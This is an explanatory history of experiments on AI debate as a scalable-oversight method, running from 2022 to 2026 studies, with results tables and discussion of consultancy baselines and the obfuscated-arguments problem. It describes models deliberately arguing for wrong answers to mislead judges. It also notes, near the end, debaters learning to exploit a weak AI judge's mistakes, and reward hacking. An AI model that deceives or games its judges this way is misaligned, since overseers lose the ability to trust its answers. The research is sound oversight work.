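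Sam Bowman, who worked on both studies, didn't give up on debate after these results. With Tamera Lanham of Anthropic he drafted a research agenda for the two institutions. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, quoted its main features. It kept the central idea of the 2018 proposal, two AI debaters trained by self-play to win over a judge, but changed much of the rest:

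- The experimenters assign the two answers, so one debater always has to defend a wrong one.
- No rules force the debate down a single branch. The judge reads the whole exchange rather than ruling on one narrow dispute at the end.
- Judges train on questions with known answers and learn which kinds of argument to trust.
- The judge can leave a debate undecided when neither side makes a complete case.

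The last change was a response to obfuscated arguments. If the judge doesn't have to pick a winner, a dishonest debater gains nothing by hiding a flaw in an argument too long to check, but an honest debater whose argument is too long to check can't win either.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman accepted that many debates might never settle, as long as people could rely on the answers from those that did. If the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, he said, "we're stuck". He noted that the 2018 proposal aimed to handle such cases, but he thought theorists had to solve open problems before anyone could build that version.

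So the new teams worked around the problem that had stopped the OpenAI experiments by choosing a smaller goal that didn't require solving it. In principle, the OpenAI team could have done the same at the end of 2020, but it had less reason to because Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that could draw out all of a model's knowledge.

### Human debaters and the consultancy baseline

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, returned to QuALITY but hid the story from the judge. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from the university's competitive debate team. Debates ran as follows:

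1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and states a probability for each.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotation.
3. The judge gives updated probabilities, asks questions if they want to, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and the process repeats from step 3.

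The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Tossing a coin at the start scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, but one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Like the OpenAI team's scoring rule, this one rewarded honest probabilities, and it also encouraged judges to stop when another round was unlikely to teach them much.

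In June 2023 the team also introduced consultancy, a baseline for testing whether having a second debater helps the judge. A single consultant, assigned the right or wrong answer with equal probability, argues to the judge unopposed. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge sees as much text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person rates the output of a single model that may have learned to sound truthful without being truthful.

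They ran each format with people and with GPT-4 as the experts. The judges were always people.

| Experts and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate between people beat consultancy by ten points, and the debates were about a third shorter. Only in human debate did the average judge score better than a coin toss, which the team attributed to the penalty for extra rounds. The evidence that debate beat consultancy is decent but not overwhelming, with a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in 25. The team added consultancy partway through, so the mix of judges differed between conditions. A correction for this left the *p*-value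 just under 0.05.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used the available evidence well. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled experts should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

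With GPT-4, the second debater made no measurable difference. The model repeated quotations it had already given and often failed to address its opponent's points. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, fooled their judges 40% of the time. Because judges could already spot most of GPT-4's lies, an opponent who exposed them added little. Michael and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's training in honesty, or prompts that didn't bring out its full ability, could also explain the result.

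### Models on both sides

Anthropic began its experiments by asking whether models at the level of Claude 2, its 2023 language model, were good enough for debate research. Each debater wrote one long statement without seeing the other's. The judge was another copy of Claude 2 that couldn't see the story. Training rewarded a debater according to how strongly the judge favoured its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

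Radhakrishnan then tested the judge on 500 new questions. Its accuracy was 73.1% before this training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The advantage from reading the debate grew from about 6 points to 11, which suggests that the judge was learning to evaluate arguments rather than to guess which answers look right. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, as they would have to if debate is to keep working as models improve.

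Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find that trend in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The lead author was at University College London, and others came from Anthropic and several smaller organisations. They used GPT-4-Turbo and other models as debaters over three rounds, again with a story hidden from the judge and a tool that verified quotations. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection didn't use the correct answers.

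| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As debaters became more persuasive, the model judge's accuracy rose, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Longer debates didn't help, and model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Letting human judges ask questions made no difference. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

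The model judge scored 54% in consultancy, which makes debate look better than it should. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, since half of the consultants are wrong. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said this judge had agreed with the consultant around 90% of the time. The human judges were harder to fool, so the ten-point gap in their results is better evidence.

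Michael's group followed up with *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), which used a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved. To isolate the effect of the training, the group compared models trained for debate with models trained as lone consultants, giving the judge one statement for each answer in both cases. The judge was more accurate with the models trained for debate, apparently because having to beat an opponent had taught them to write statements that were more useful to a judge.

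### The share of the work done by quotations

The positive results agree with the failures of 2022 better than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only quotations and debates with only arguments. The model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had also found that judges did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

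In both cases, the judge benefited from having two sides choose the evidence, but giving them room to interpret it helped the liar. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had also relied on evidence of this kind, since every pixel a debater revealed was real. Khan and colleagues wrote that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to tell.

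Debate can still be useful, because many real disputes depend on sources that both sides can cite. But the experiments provide less evidence about whether a judge can follow a difficult chain of reasoning, which was the main subject of the OpenAI physics debates.

### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much depended on the hidden text. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

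Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it did worse than letting the judge read the article. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak comparison, because half of the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer, and said that a clear win over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate.

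They also let the expert choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. When the expert argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often. In training, a judge who approves a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

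The results without hidden text may have been weak partly because the debaters had not been trained to debate. Judging an argument may also be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers tune them to answer questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suspected this and recommended training the judges or using human ones.

### Prior beliefs and weaker AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues, mostly from Argentine institutions, tested people and models as judges on the same material. They were interested in judges who start out with a mistaken belief. In earlier studies, a judge who picked the right answer after a debate might have known it already. Researchers had usually dealt with this by testing how well judges do without any debate. Carro and colleagues instead asked the same judges for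 their answers before and after the debate.

They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One development was supersonic passenger aircraft. Somebody who believes that they never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The experiment worked as follows:

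1. The team recorded each judge's general belief about the topic, and arranged the groups so that about half started with the correct belief and half with the false one.
2. The judge chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence level.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed.
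4. The judge chose again.

Because beliefs are balanced, a debate can move judges in either direction. A gain in accuracy shows that more of them moved towards the truth than away from it.

| Judge | Format | Before | After | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

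The rows for AI judges come from tests in which the team didn't first give the model a belief. Across the other models and settings, debate rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. Accuracy for groups of people rose even higher, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when they voted and more confident votes counted for more. Voting didn't significantly help groups of models.

The human result is encouraging, partly because there was no hidden text and no tool to verify quotations, but it is fragile. The people who read debates started ten points below those who met a consultant, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only about nine points ahead. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, and with groups of around 100, a gap of that size could easily be chance. When the final question concerned a different statement on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but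 the *p*-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the correction carried over.

The contrast in the title also needs some care, because GPT-5.2 did improve, and the two models in the table were already right about 85% of the time, so debate had far less to correct. Still, a judge model does most of the judging in the 2018 design, and several experiments since have used only model judges. If such models can't be trusted to learn from a debate as people do, developers may need more human judgement than they had hoped.

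### Why these experiments didn't meet the obfuscated arguments problem

Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. This is mostly because the debates were about short stories. An argument is obfuscated only if neither debater can find its flaw, and a debater who has read a short story can usually find the flaw in a claim about it.

In the alien ship debate, the dishonest writer argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters because they wanted their captives unharmed. The honest writer answered that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Both writers had read the whole story and could check this. Rereading would not, however, have helped Barnes find the faulty step in the argument about water squirting from two pipes.

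The arguments were also short. The human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and finished in fewer than three rounds, so judges didn't have to trust dozens of steps at once. Longer debates on this task would not have been a better test because, as Bowman pointed out, debaters who keep quoting eventually reveal the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore them.

A powerful AI system might have information that its judge lacks, or it might reason in ways the judge can't follow. Hidden-text tasks therefore separate these two advantages, and these experiments mostly tested the first. The obfuscated arguments problem comes from the second, though it could also arise from knowledge that a model has learned from a huge number of examples. Michael and colleagues listed this case among their open problems, because a debater with an expert's intuition may have no passage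 to quote in support of it.

Bowman's group knew it needed a harder test, so it built GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that stump even scientists from other fields who have half an hour and a search engine. In December 2023 Bowman wrote in his slides that full debates on these questions would have to wait for better models. In July 2024 DeepMind included GPQA among its nine tasks, and it was one of those on which debate added little. Nobody searched those debates for hidden flaws, and weak debaters or weak judges would have produced the same outcome, so the result doesn't show that obfuscation was to blame.

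### What the dates show

The table lists the studies in order. "Partial" means that theorists had published protocols that avoid the problem for some kinds of argument.

| Study | Released | Run from | Debaters | Needed models newer than 2020? | Answer to obfuscated arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | April 2022 | New York University | People | No | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | October 2022 | New York University | People | No | None |
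| Michael and colleagues | November 2023 | New York University | People and GPT-4 | Only for GPT-4's part | None until that month |
| Radhakrishnan | November 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | Yes | None until that month |
| Khan and colleagues | February 2024 | University College London and others | Several models | Yes | Partial |
| Kenton and colleagues | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Yes | Partial |
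| Arnesen and colleagues | September 2024 | New York University | Fine-tuned Llama | Yes | Partial |
| Carro and colleagues | October 2026 | Argentina and Italy | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Partial |

Debate experiments resumed before there was a substantial theoretical reply to the problem of obfuscated arguments. The New York University group ran pilots for its third study in autumn 2022 and finished collecting debates in August 2023, three months before the first such reply. The reply doesn't seem to have changed later experiments, since most still used short arguments about hidden texts.

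The first two studies and the main part of the third needed no AI debaters, only people, a website and a set of questions. QuALITY didn't exist in 2020, but creating it required no new technology. The experiment that OpenAI's team planned and dropped in 2019 included a comparison close to consultancy. If the team had run that experiment on a task like QuALITY, it could have had a measured result before the lull began.

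Better models still mattered to the people who restarted the work. Although no model took part in the April 2022 study, it was meant as a first step towards training models to write such arguments. Bowman said that his group had used people because models weren't yet reliable enough, and that as of early 2023 models were only just becoming able to handle questions about stories this long. For one test, Khan and colleagues had to switch to shorter articles because the version of GPT-3.5 they were training could read only about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, at a time.

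Models had been able to do restricted forms of the task for years. Khan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and others in which models debated by selecting statements from a text, without writing their own arguments. This was closer to the later successful designs than it may have seemed, because much of their benefit came from quotations. Perez later co-wrote both the April 2022 study and the February 2024 one.

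The new teams had several things that OpenAI's group had lacked. QuALITY gave them hundreds of questions with known answers and an easy way to withhold information from the judge, so they could report success rates instead of impressions. Consultancy gave them a standard comparison that other laboratories could copy, as DeepMind did. They also had the necessary labour. The 2023 study took nearly a year from its first pilots, and Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of human judging. Bowman's slides list government, company and philanthropic funding for the New York University work, and Anthropic could train its own models.

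None of the original group's main debate researchers ran any of these experiments, though members of the group helped, mostly as advisers. Michael and colleagues thanked Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft, and Akbir Khan thanked Barnes and Richard Ngo for conversations over several years.

The new studies tested debate as an improvement on RLHF, using consultancy to represent RLHF at its worst. RLHF also made the experiments harder, because the available models had already learned to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede, so they had to adjust their prompts and choose more plausible wrong answers to keep the debate going.

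Researchers have since begun to use debate for training, its original purpose. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. In one, training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and others, models trained through debate were less prone to reward hacking than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how trainers measure success.
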